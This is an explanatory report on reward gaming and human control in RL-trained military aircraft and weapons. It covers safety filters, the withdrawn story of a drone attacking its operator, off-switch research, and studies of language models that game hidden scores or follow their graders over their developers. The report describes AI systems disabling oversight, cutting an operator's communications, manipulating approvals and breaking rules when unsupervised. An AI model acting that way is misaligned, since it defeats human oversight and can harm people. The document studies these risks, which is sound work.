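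| Cost missing from the reward | Same turn, high reward | The aircraft escapes but pays the cost |
| Transfer error | Different turn or flight path | Could go either way |

The second test matters because the missile was simulated even in the live flights. If the training software modelled the missile badly, for example by letting it lose track of a target that pushes into negative g, the flight test may have had the same flaw. Flying a real aircraft would then not reveal that this manoeuvre fails against a real missile.

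Lockheed Martin has software for part of the first test. The company can recreate an agent's flight in simulation, and it has tried monitoring algorithms that measure how closely an agent's performance in the air matches its performance in simulation. These tools should help catch transfer errors, but an agent that exploits a flaw in the missile would still pass, because it behaves the same way in simulation and in the air.

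Whether the reward function should penalize negative g depends on the aircraft. Negative g can disorient a crew, but it matters much less on an uncrewed drone if the airframe can withstand it. Engineers could add the penalty, retrain the agent and measure how much its escape rate falls. If the rate stays the same, the turn had no tactical value. This test would require the original reward function, which is not public.

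Choosing the highest-scoring agents from dozens of candidates also optimises for the score. If the score has a flaw, agents that exploit it are more likely to be chosen, even if none of them was trained on that score.

### Real sensors in 2026

In April 2026 the X-62A tests moved on to real sensor data. An infrared sensor on the aircraft tracked a T-38 jet, and an agent used the data to steer the X-62A into position for an intercept. It did this 27 times in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company calls the intercepts successful but does not give the number of failed attempts.

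The agent now has to act on sensor measurements that may be late, noisy or missing, which makes the test harder than the 2023 dogfights. Odd manoeuvres are also harder to explain, because they could come from the sensor as well as from the reward or the simulator.

A parallel project tested improved rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026). The public description does not explain how these rules work, but such safety filters, which aerospace engineers call run time assurance, have a large research literature.

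### How a safety filter works

A safety filter between the policy and the aircraft's controls checks each command and changes any that would lead the aircraft to break a limit, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. Checking only the current altitude is not enough, because an aircraft in a steep dive at 10,100 feet cannot pull up in time.

The filter therefore needs a safe set, which contains every situation from which the aircraft can still stay within its limits. Say the aircraft is descending at 400 feet per second, and its hardest pull-up reduces that by 64 feet per second each second. Stopping the descent uses up

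400² / (2 × 64) = 1,250 feet

At this rate of descent, the safe set begins at 11,250 feet. Engineers can define the set with a formula like this one, or have the filter simulate a backup manoeuvre many times a second to check that it would still work.

The simplest filter is a switch that predicts where the policy's next command will take the aircraft. If the predicted state is inside the safe set, the filter passes the command through. If not, a backup controller takes over and, in this case, pulls up as hard as it can. The backup controller is ordinary software that engineers can analyse, and it doesn't need to be good at dogfighting.

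Another kind of filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the aircraft safe. It limits how fast the aircraft may use up its margin, meaning its height above the edge of the safe set. One possible rule is that a margin of 100 feet may shrink by at most 100 feet per second, a margin of 400 feet by at most 400, and so on. For a descent of 400 feet per second, the rule gives these minimum commands:

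| Altitude | Margin | Minimum pull-up, in feet per second each second |
|---|---|---|
| 11,650 feet | 400 feet | 0 |
| 11,350 feet | 100 feet | 48 |
| 11,250 feet | 0 feet | 64 |

If the policy commands a pull-up of 20 at 11,350 feet, this filter raises it to 48. It leaves a command of 50 unchanged. A switching filter would let both commands through at that altitude and then apply the full 64 at the edge.

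### A filter on the X-62A

In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a filter that blends two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the formula as

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. If the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second and the backup rolls away at 20, then at λ = 0.5 the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at only 10 degrees per second. The backup manoeuvre was a level turn of up to 180 degrees.

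Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, g and position. The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of the forbidden airspace in the others. It never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft sometimes exceeded the g limit by a fraction of a g because its real controls were more complex than the filter's model of them. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down.

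A hostile pilot is a fairly good stand-in for a policy that earns reward by crossing a limit. But a policy trained against the filter could make millions of attempts and might find a weakness that one pilot would miss. Singletary and colleagues designed the filter to supervise AI as well as people, though no AI flew in these tests. They left collision avoidance with other aircraft for future work.

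### Agents that came to depend on their filter

A filter can also change what a policy learns. If the filter catches every dangerous command during training and the policy receives no penalty, nothing teaches the policy to stop giving such commands. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, including Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022).

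The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. The researchers compared 88 combinations of two RL algorithms, four kinds of filter and several ways of using the filter in training. They trained ten agents for each combination, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. They then tested every agent 100 times with the filter on and off. An agent that had learned to be safe by itself should do equally well either way.

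These are the docking results for one algorithm and one filter, a switch that simulates its backup manoeuvre:

| Task | Penalty when the filter intervened | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

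In the first row, agents that looked nearly perfect with the filter failed about two-thirds of the time without it. A small penalty each time the filter intervened reduced the agents' dependence on it in two dimensions and removed it in three. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that chance plays a large part, because agents trained the same way with different random seeds turned out differently.

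The problem may also not show up in success rates. When the filter was a switch that used a formula for the safe set, agents trained without a penalty for interventions docked in two dimensions 85% of the time with the filter on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a speed limit on an average of 155 out of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter off and broke a limit on only about one step per attempt.

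Agents trained with no filter and no penalty broke the speed limits about half the time, because their reward covered docking but not the limits. The filter stopped the speeding without correcting the reward. In many of the experiments, training without a filter and penalising violations directly gave the best results. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real aircraft, where the researchers' second choice, a filter with a penalty for interventions, would be safer.

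None of the tasks involved an aircraft, and the researchers did not vary the size of the penalty. The on-off test would still be useful for a fighter agent, as long as the filter is turned off only in a simulator. If the agent does much worse without the filter, it will be dangerous whenever the filter fails.

### Newer filters and their weak points

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty. The project, which included researchers from the US Naval Academy and Naval Research Laboratory, trained policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it. A filter looked one step ahead and switched to a backup controller if necessary, and the policy lost 100 points for each switch. On a simulated four-rotor drone, the trained policy stopped triggering the filter.

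In the same study, a method that only discourages violations on average, without a filter, produced violation rates of up to 35%. A hard filter is stricter because it checks every step, but its mathematical guarantee depends on a simplified model that is accurate only near a steady state such as hovering, and a dogfighting aircraft is seldom near one. The guarantee did not apply to the most complex drone tested, though the filter worked in practice.

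Overriding a policy can also interrupt a sensible plan. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two filters for small drones that had learned to keep apart and then received poor satellite positioning. Both filters used the same worst-case estimate. The first corrected the drones' actions and brought no measurable safety gain. It looked only one step ahead and blocked avoidance manoeuvres that take several steps. The second corrected what the policies observed, which let them carry out those manoeuvres, and it cut near collisions by 90%.

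That approach relies on the policy having learned to avoid danger. If the policy had learned to pass close to other aircraft because its reward favoured this, more cautious observations might not change its behaviour.

### What a filter can't check

Filters work well for limits on altitude, separation, g and position, because engineers can write these limits as formulas over quantities the aircraft measures. A reliable filter with a 500-foot separation limit would have prevented Heron's closest passes in AlphaDogfight, whatever the scoring rewarded. A filter can also stop a weapon from firing outside an approved area, or when a friendly aircraft with a known position is in the line of fire.

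An aircraft can attack the wrong target, such as an ambulance, while staying above its minimum altitude, keeping its distance and remaining inside the approved area. To prevent this, the filter would need a measurement of what the target is. Similarly, limits on speed and force would not have stopped the robot arm in *CRITICHACK* from opening the wrong drawer, because it opened that drawer with normal movements.

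Engineers could give the filter an image classifier, but the filter's safety would then depend on the classifier. If the policy uses the same classifier, or even the same camera, one error can affect both the policy and the filter. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns of this shared failure when a filter and the system it supervises use the same corrupted sensor data. A separate sensor would help, as would a person with independent information about the target.

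### Which weapons use learned controllers

The evidence on reward gaming applies most directly to weapons whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning. As of December 2026, no fielded weapon is publicly confirmed to have such a controller. The confirmed military examples are test aircraft, and accounts of them don't always include the training method.

| System | Status | What the software does | Trained by RL? |
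|---|---|---|---|
| Shield AI's agents on the X-62A | Flight tests | Dogfighting | Yes |
| Have Remy agents on the X-62A | Flight tests | Evading simulated missiles | Not stated |
| Agents in the April 2026 X-62A tests | Flight tests | Intercepts using an infrared sensor | Not stated |
| US drones meant to fly with crewed fighters | Near-fielded | Take-off, patrol and landing | Not stated |
| Attack drones with image recognition | Fielded | Recognising or following a target | Not needed for recognition |

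Drones close to being fielded include Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, both part of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. The Aviationist (February 2026) described their expected tasks as taking off, patrolling along preset waypoints, releasing weapons on command, returning and landing. Conventional software can do all of this. Later versions are meant to evade missiles without help.

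RL may still be used in such aircraft soon. Shield AI writes that the methods it used on the X-62A are shaping its other products, with RL "where appropriate". Search also describes the Air Force's plan, under a programme called VENOM, to fit ordinary F-16s with autonomy software that uses their operational sensors.

Image recognition is already used in combat, including on attack drones in Ukraine. In a common design, an operator picks a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone heading towards it if jamming cuts the radio link. Engineers train the recognition network on labelled images, and ordinary guidance software can steer the drone. Such a drone can mistake a tractor for a tank, but this is reward gaming only if engineers also used the network's output as the reward for training a controller.

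### Secrecy and the lack of known cases

There appears to be no publicly documented case of reward gaming in a deployed weapon, but this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. If few or no deployed weapons have RL-trained controllers, there have been few chances for it to happen. Where it could have happened, the results may be secret. The outcome of the 2023 dogfights is classified, as were the sensor feeds used in the 2026 intercepts. Dantas and colleagues note that data from real military aircraft are often classified too.

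Under heavy secrecy, hearing of no cases should hardly change an estimate of whether one has occurred. For example, an arbitrary starting estimate of 30% should fall to about 8% if 80% of such cases would become public, but only to about 28% if 10% would.

Even a public accident might not settle the matter, because outsiders would lack the reward function they need to check for gaming.

Engineers probably catch most reward gaming in simulation, so the most useful missing records may be about agents that never flew. Lockheed Martin started Have Remy with dozens of agents and chose only a few for flight. Its public accounts do not explain why it rejected the others. A list of reasons, even without tactical details, would give outsiders a first estimate of how often gaming occurs in military training.

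## The story of the drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator's vetoes were lowering its score. No such simulation had taken place, and a correction followed on 2 June. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real system behaves, but its argument about incentives can be tested with simple arithmetic.

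### What Colonel Hamilton said

The colonel was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and also worked on VENOM, the programme to fit F-16s with autonomy software. He was speaking at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on 23 and 24 May, according to *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation …* (Tuquero, 2023).

The society published highlights of the talks, and The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was …* reproduces the passage. In Colonel Hamilton's account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Sometimes the operator refused, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

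He told the story in the first person, saying "we" had trained the drone, and several news outlets repeated it as fact. One was the military news site Task & Purpose, which later added the denial to its article, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, but kept the headline.

On 2 June the society added a note to its website reporting that Colonel Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the Air Force had run any such simulation.

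Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) could not establish who devised the thought experiment. The War Zone pointed out that a headquarters spokesperson might not know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where the colonel led a test group. But the colonel has withdrawn his story, and Full Fact found no evidence that the events took place. The Air Force's denial covers only tests of this kind. Learned agents had already flown the X-62A against simulated opponents in December 2022.

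Colonel Hamilton stood by the argument, saying the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

### The value of a missing veto

Suppose ten missile sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes half of them. A drone that obeys earns 50 points. If no veto can reach the drone, and it may fire unless told not to, it can destroy all ten sites and earn 100. The table compares three behaviors under four scoring rules. In the last two columns, the drone acts before the operator has ruled on any site.

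| Scoring rule | Obey | Attack the operator | Cut communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site destroyed | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, minus 100 for harming the operator | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| The same, minus another 100 for damaging the tower | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points per approved site destroyed | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules match the two halves of Colonel Hamilton's story. The penalty for attacking the operator removes the incentive to do so, but it doesn't change the incentive to cut communications, because the drone still earns points for sites the operator would have vetoed. A penalty for damaging the tower removes the incentive to attack it too, but the drone would still earn 100 points if it missed the operator's messages in any other way.

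The size of the penalty also matters. With ten sites, a penalty of 100 is enough, since anything above 50 makes obeying the better choice. With 30 sites, the same penalty is too small, because obeying earns 150 and attacking the operator earns 300 − 100 = 200. The crash penalties that Knox and colleagues audited had a similar fault.

Rewarding only approved strikes removes the drone's reason to silence the operator, because without an operator there are no approvals. It also gives the drone a reason to seek more approvals. If the drone can raise the number of approved sites from five to eight by choosing which images the operator sees, it earns 80 instead of 50, even if the three extra sites are not legitimate targets. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object earned its reward in a similar way.

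In a simulator, the designers know which sites are legitimate targets, so they could score the strikes on that basis instead. Suppose the drone gains 10 points for each legitimate target it destroys and loses 10 for anything else, regardless of which messages get through. If the five vetoes were all correct, destroying everything earns 0 and destroying only the legitimate targets earns 50. The drone then gains nothing by cutting communications or misleading the operator. But this scoring depends on the simulator classifying targets correctly, and the operator is there partly because a real battlefield will contain cases that the designers did not think of.

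The War Zone asked why the designers of such a system would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking the attack altogether, for example with a geofence. A safety filter could block attacks on an operator or a tower at a known position. Alternatively, a lock could prevent the weapon from firing without a coded approval. A drone that cuts communications then can't receive approval, so it earns nothing under any of the four rules.

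*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this kind of separation for AI agents in general, advising developers to build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with them. Its definition of interruptibility also requires that people can reverse what an agent has done. Nobody can reverse a missile strike, so for a weapon the control has to act before launch.

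However, a lock does not correct the reward. Under the first rule, the policy still gets more reward for every vetoed site it hits, so training would favour exploiting any weakness the policy found in the lock.

### What training would need

The arithmetic ranks the outcomes, but a policy reaches the highest-scoring one only if training leads it there. For that to happen, the simulation has to meet several conditions.

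The simulator must include the operator and the radio link as objects that the drone can damage, and damaging them must stop the vetoes. Many simulators would not include them. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, for example, each program faced one other F-16, with no operator to attack. A programmer would have to add the operator's position, the tower and the effect of losing either one.

Vetoes must also occur during training, and often enough that attacking the tower increases the drone's reward. If engineers train a policy to hit sites and add the approval step afterwards, training will never have rewarded the policy for avoiding a veto. Even with vetoes in training, cutting communications may use up a missile. If the drone carries ten missiles and has to fire one at the tower, it can destroy only nine sites, for a reward of 90. When the operator vetoes one site in 20, obeying earns 95 on average,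 so leaving the tower alone is better. In this example, attacking the tower earns more than obeying only if the veto rate is above 10%.

Finally, the attack has to occur in practice before training can reinforce it. Suppose a drone that has already learned to hit missile sites also destroys the tower in one rollout out of 100,000. In 5,040 practice runs, the number used for the drawer-opening arm, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing the attack at all. In a million runs, it would happen about ten times. Shield AI ran millions of simulated dogfights a day, so training at that scale could include such a rare event, but a handful of examples may have little effect on the policy.

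The delay in reward makes the attack harder to learn. Destroying the tower earns no extra points until the drone goes on to destroy sites that the operator would have vetoed, so a drone that can't yet hit those sites gains nothing from the attack. By the time it can, it may be trying fewer new things, because many RL algorithms reduce random exploration as training goes on.

Colonel Hamilton said that the system "started realizing" what the operator was doing, but RL can produce the attack without any such realization. If the rollouts in which the operator died scored 100 and the others scored 50, training would make the attack more common even in a policy with no concept of an operator. His outcome is plausible in the sense that the scoring he described favours it, but that doesn't show how often training would produce it. Researchers could find out fairly easily by building the scenario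 in a simple simulator and counting the training runs that end with the tower destroyed.

### Learning algorithms that ignore interruptions

Researchers had studied the general problem before Colonel Hamilton's talk. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting a box indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If both jobs take equally long, going outside earns only 0.5 on average. The interruptions therefore teach the robot to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it dry.

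Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's actions instead of as part of the task. Whether it works depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, uses

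reward + γ × value of the best next action

while the similar algorithm Sarsa uses

reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Suppose the drone is approaching a site worth 10 points, with γ = 1, and half the time the operator takes over and turns it away, for 0 points. Q-learning assigns the approach a value of 10, because firing is still the best next action. Sarsa assigns it 5, the average of the actual outcomes. Over ten sites, a Sarsa drone would estimate 50 points with the tower standing and 100 without it. A Q-learning drone would estimate 100 either way, so destroying the tower would not raise its estimate.

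Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which then uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. They also showed that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

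The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a world with finitely many situations, in which the agent tries every action in every situation over and over. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safe. Many of the algorithms that now train robots are policy-search methods.

A more basic limit is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct, whereas the drone in the story earns points for sites it should leave alone. A safely interruptible version would not attack the tower, but it would keep heading for forbidden sites, and the operator would have to stop it every time.

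### A reason to defer

Another approach is to design the machine so that the operator's decision helps it meet its objective. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose a strike is worth 10 if the site is a missile battery and −30 if it is anything else, and the drone puts the chance of a battery at 80%. The expected values are:

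- Firing without asking: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- Switching off: 0
- Asking an operator who always decides correctly: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Asking is best because the operator prevents the bad strikes and allows the good ones. If the operator makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, the value of asking falls to 8 − 14e, which is still better than firing without asking if e is below about 43%.

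If the drone is certain that the site is a battery, firing without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 10 × (1 − e), where e is the chance of a mistaken veto. Asking therefore has no advantage, and it is worse if e is above zero. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) similarly conclude that, when people reason imperfectly, an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

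The drone in Colonel Hamilton's story is certain of its objective, which is to maximise a fixed score, so it can't learn from a veto whether the score is right. To apply the off-switch game, engineers would have to design the drone differently, so that it treats a veto as evidence that the strike was a bad idea.

### The off switch in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned problems like these into small tests. An agent moves around a grid and earns a visible reward, while a hidden score measures whether it behaved as the designers wanted. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the off-switch test, in which the agent has to reach a goal and one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent. The agent should not disable this off switch or avoid it to earn more reward.

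Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave these tests to four language models without training them on the tasks. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, had a hidden score of 41 on the off-switch test, about the maximum. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked straight into it and, once shut down, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". An evaluator who saw only the score would have credited the model with accepting interruption.

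The researchers also trained smaller models with RL, though not on the off-switch test. In the closest task, taking a shortcut lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it as a violation. Before training, the models showed no gap between the two scores. Afterwards, two of the three models with 7 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A model with 14 billion parameters reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 before the researchers ran out of budget. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the gap but did not prevent it.

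RL can therefore teach a language model to break a rule when nobody is there to enforce it. But Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a lack of exploration, since the models found the shortcut at once and never tried the safer route. The drone's easy strategy is to destroy approved sites, and it would find the attack on the tower only by exploring. The same tendency to settle on the first strategy that works might therefore keep a drone obedient, at least under the scoring in the story.

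### Language models that follow their graders

An agent that could reason about its scoring would not have to find the tower by chance. Some evidence suggests that RL pushes language models toward such reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. This is narrower than reward gaming, which can happen in a policy that has no representation of a grader.

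A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which the reverse is true. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

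| Stage of training | Broke the promise when told the grader rewards completion | Broke it when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations taken together, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

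The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published the same month and written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for explaining when such traits spread. It breaks down changes in how common a trait is by the training pressures that cause them. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the hypothesis that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

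A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose each task has its own habit that works only there, while reward-seeking works on every task but starts with a thousandth of the weight of any one habit. Suppose also that every update on a task multiplies the weight of each strategy that works on it by 1.1. After 100 updates on one task, reward-seeking and that task's habit have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking is still a thousand times weaker. If the 100 updates are split equally among ten tasks, each habit grows by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, while reward-seeking grows by 1.1^100, or about 13,800. Reward-seeking then has about five times the weight of any one habit.

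By this reasoning, a drone trained only to attack missile sites should be under less pressure to become a reward-seeker than a language model trained on thousands of different problems. It may also lack the information it would need to become one. The agents that flew the X-62A in 2022 worked from a short list of numbers about their opponent, and such data doesn't describe a grader. A language model's training data includes a lot of text about how people train and test models, and the o3 experiment worked by adding more such text.

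The o3 models also had no operator to disable or link to cut. Breaking a promise to finish a coding task shows whose preferences a model follows, but not whether it would attack the person in charge. The studies would matter more if a military used a language model to choose targets, because the model might infer from a description of its scoring that vetoes reduce its score. Finding that a conventional controller is not a reward-seeker would offer little reassurance, since the behavior in the story requires only a flawed score and a simulation in which attacking the operator raises it.

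## Weapons rules and testing requirements

The main US rule on autonomous weapons requires tests that could reveal reward gaming, though it does not mention the problem. Whether the tests would reveal it depends largely on what testers measure and how much testing they repeat after engineers retrain a policy.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track a target, steer towards it and choose when to fire.

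Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on how the weapon was trained. If a pilot orders a drone to shoot down a particular aircraft, the drone is semi-autonomous even if an RL policy does all the flying and shooting. A drone whose policy had learned Heron's head-on passes would then have to go through the directive's tests but not its senior review, which is for autonomous weapons. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft.

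The definition of failure is wide enough to include reward gaming, because it covers any "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". The examples of causes include coding errors, jamming and decoys but not a faulty training objective, so a tester who works from the list could overlook it. The directive also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, so hitting the wrong building counts whatever the cause.

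### Testing and senior review

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", a phrase that could easily cover reward gaming. Tests must also confirm that any AI is robust according to its design requirements. This check is less helpful if the requirements contain the same mistake as the reward.

Suppose engineers reward an interceptor whenever an incoming drone disappears from its tracking display, and the design requirement is that 90% of incoming drones do so. A policy that turns the interceptor so that its radar loses the drone would earn the reward and pass the test.

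Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the directive's 2023 revision softened its standard. The earlier text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, while the new text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. This may be more realistic, since no finite set of tests can rule out a rare failure. The directive does not quantify sufficient confidence, and leaves the department's research and engineering chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

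Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also verify that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area, and that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they also check the testing, the plans for monitoring the weapon in use, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour.

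Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming missiles or other equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot use this waiver to skip the testing requirements.

Senior officials are unlikely to spot reward gaming unless the test results show it. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (October 2023) described months of unsuccessful attempts to find out how the department was carrying out the reviews.

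Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Defense Department is serious about having policies and processes, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### When a weapon changes after approval

The directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to put it outside the original approval. Retraining the same network with a corrected reward might not require a new review, even though a night of retraining can change an RL policy a lot.

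Any change to a weapon after its first operational tests must go through appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and must look for new operating states, meaning changes in the variables that describe the system's status. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of a new state. If the possible transitions between states change, the whole system may need to be tested again.

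This works well for conventional software, where a programmer might add a mode for returning to base. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour without adding a mode. After retraining, a drone that can search, track or attack may attack lorries it used to ignore, while keeping the same three modes and the same ways of switching between them. A retest that covered only its altitude limits and arming switch would miss the change.

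The Department of Defense also requires monitoring to identify when a design change makes more tests necessary to avoid unintended engagements. A careful tester could cite this requirement to justify a full retest of the drone, but the directive does not automatically require one.

### Has the directive been revised?

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The defence department does not appear to have released an update by early December, though it may have finished one. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available.

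*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule. It recommends widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. The senior review might then cover a learned policy that only recommends targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also argues for updating the definitions.

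Some Democrats in Congress fear that the revision will weaken safety protocols and human input, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions that emphasise human judgment and responsibility but also urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A separate Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would write design and safety requirements for these weapons into law.

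In 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who sets limits on the use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic would not let the department use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department rejected those limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The June memorandum is also meant to prevent suppliers from disabling or materially modifying military AI systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*. A supplier that discovers reward gaming after delivery may therefore be unable to restrict the system on its own and would have to persuade the department to act.

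### British rules

The British Ministry of Defence requires "appropriate human oversight" of military AI under Joint Service Publication 936, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In its wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the ministry describes its aim as meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

That policy also has a reliability principle, which requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits and the ministry to keep reviewing and testing this, particularly as systems learn or move into new settings. Regular retesting of systems that learn is close to what is needed to address reward gaming. But the principle has the same weakness as the American design requirements, because a weapon that games its reward will pass if the tests measure the same thing as the reward.

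Human oversight also helps only if the overseer can see the problem, which the people who judged OpenAI's simulated hand could not.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a member but the United States is not. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 still requires legal reviews when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

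A central question in such a review is whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military target. To answer it for a learned policy, lawyers need to know what happens when the policy fails. Suppose a weapon hits the right target in 92% of trials. It may be easy to use lawfully if it holds fire in the other 8%, but hitting the nearest civilian vehicle in those trials would be a serious legal problem. A review based on the weapon's intended function, or on its success rate alone, would miss this difference.

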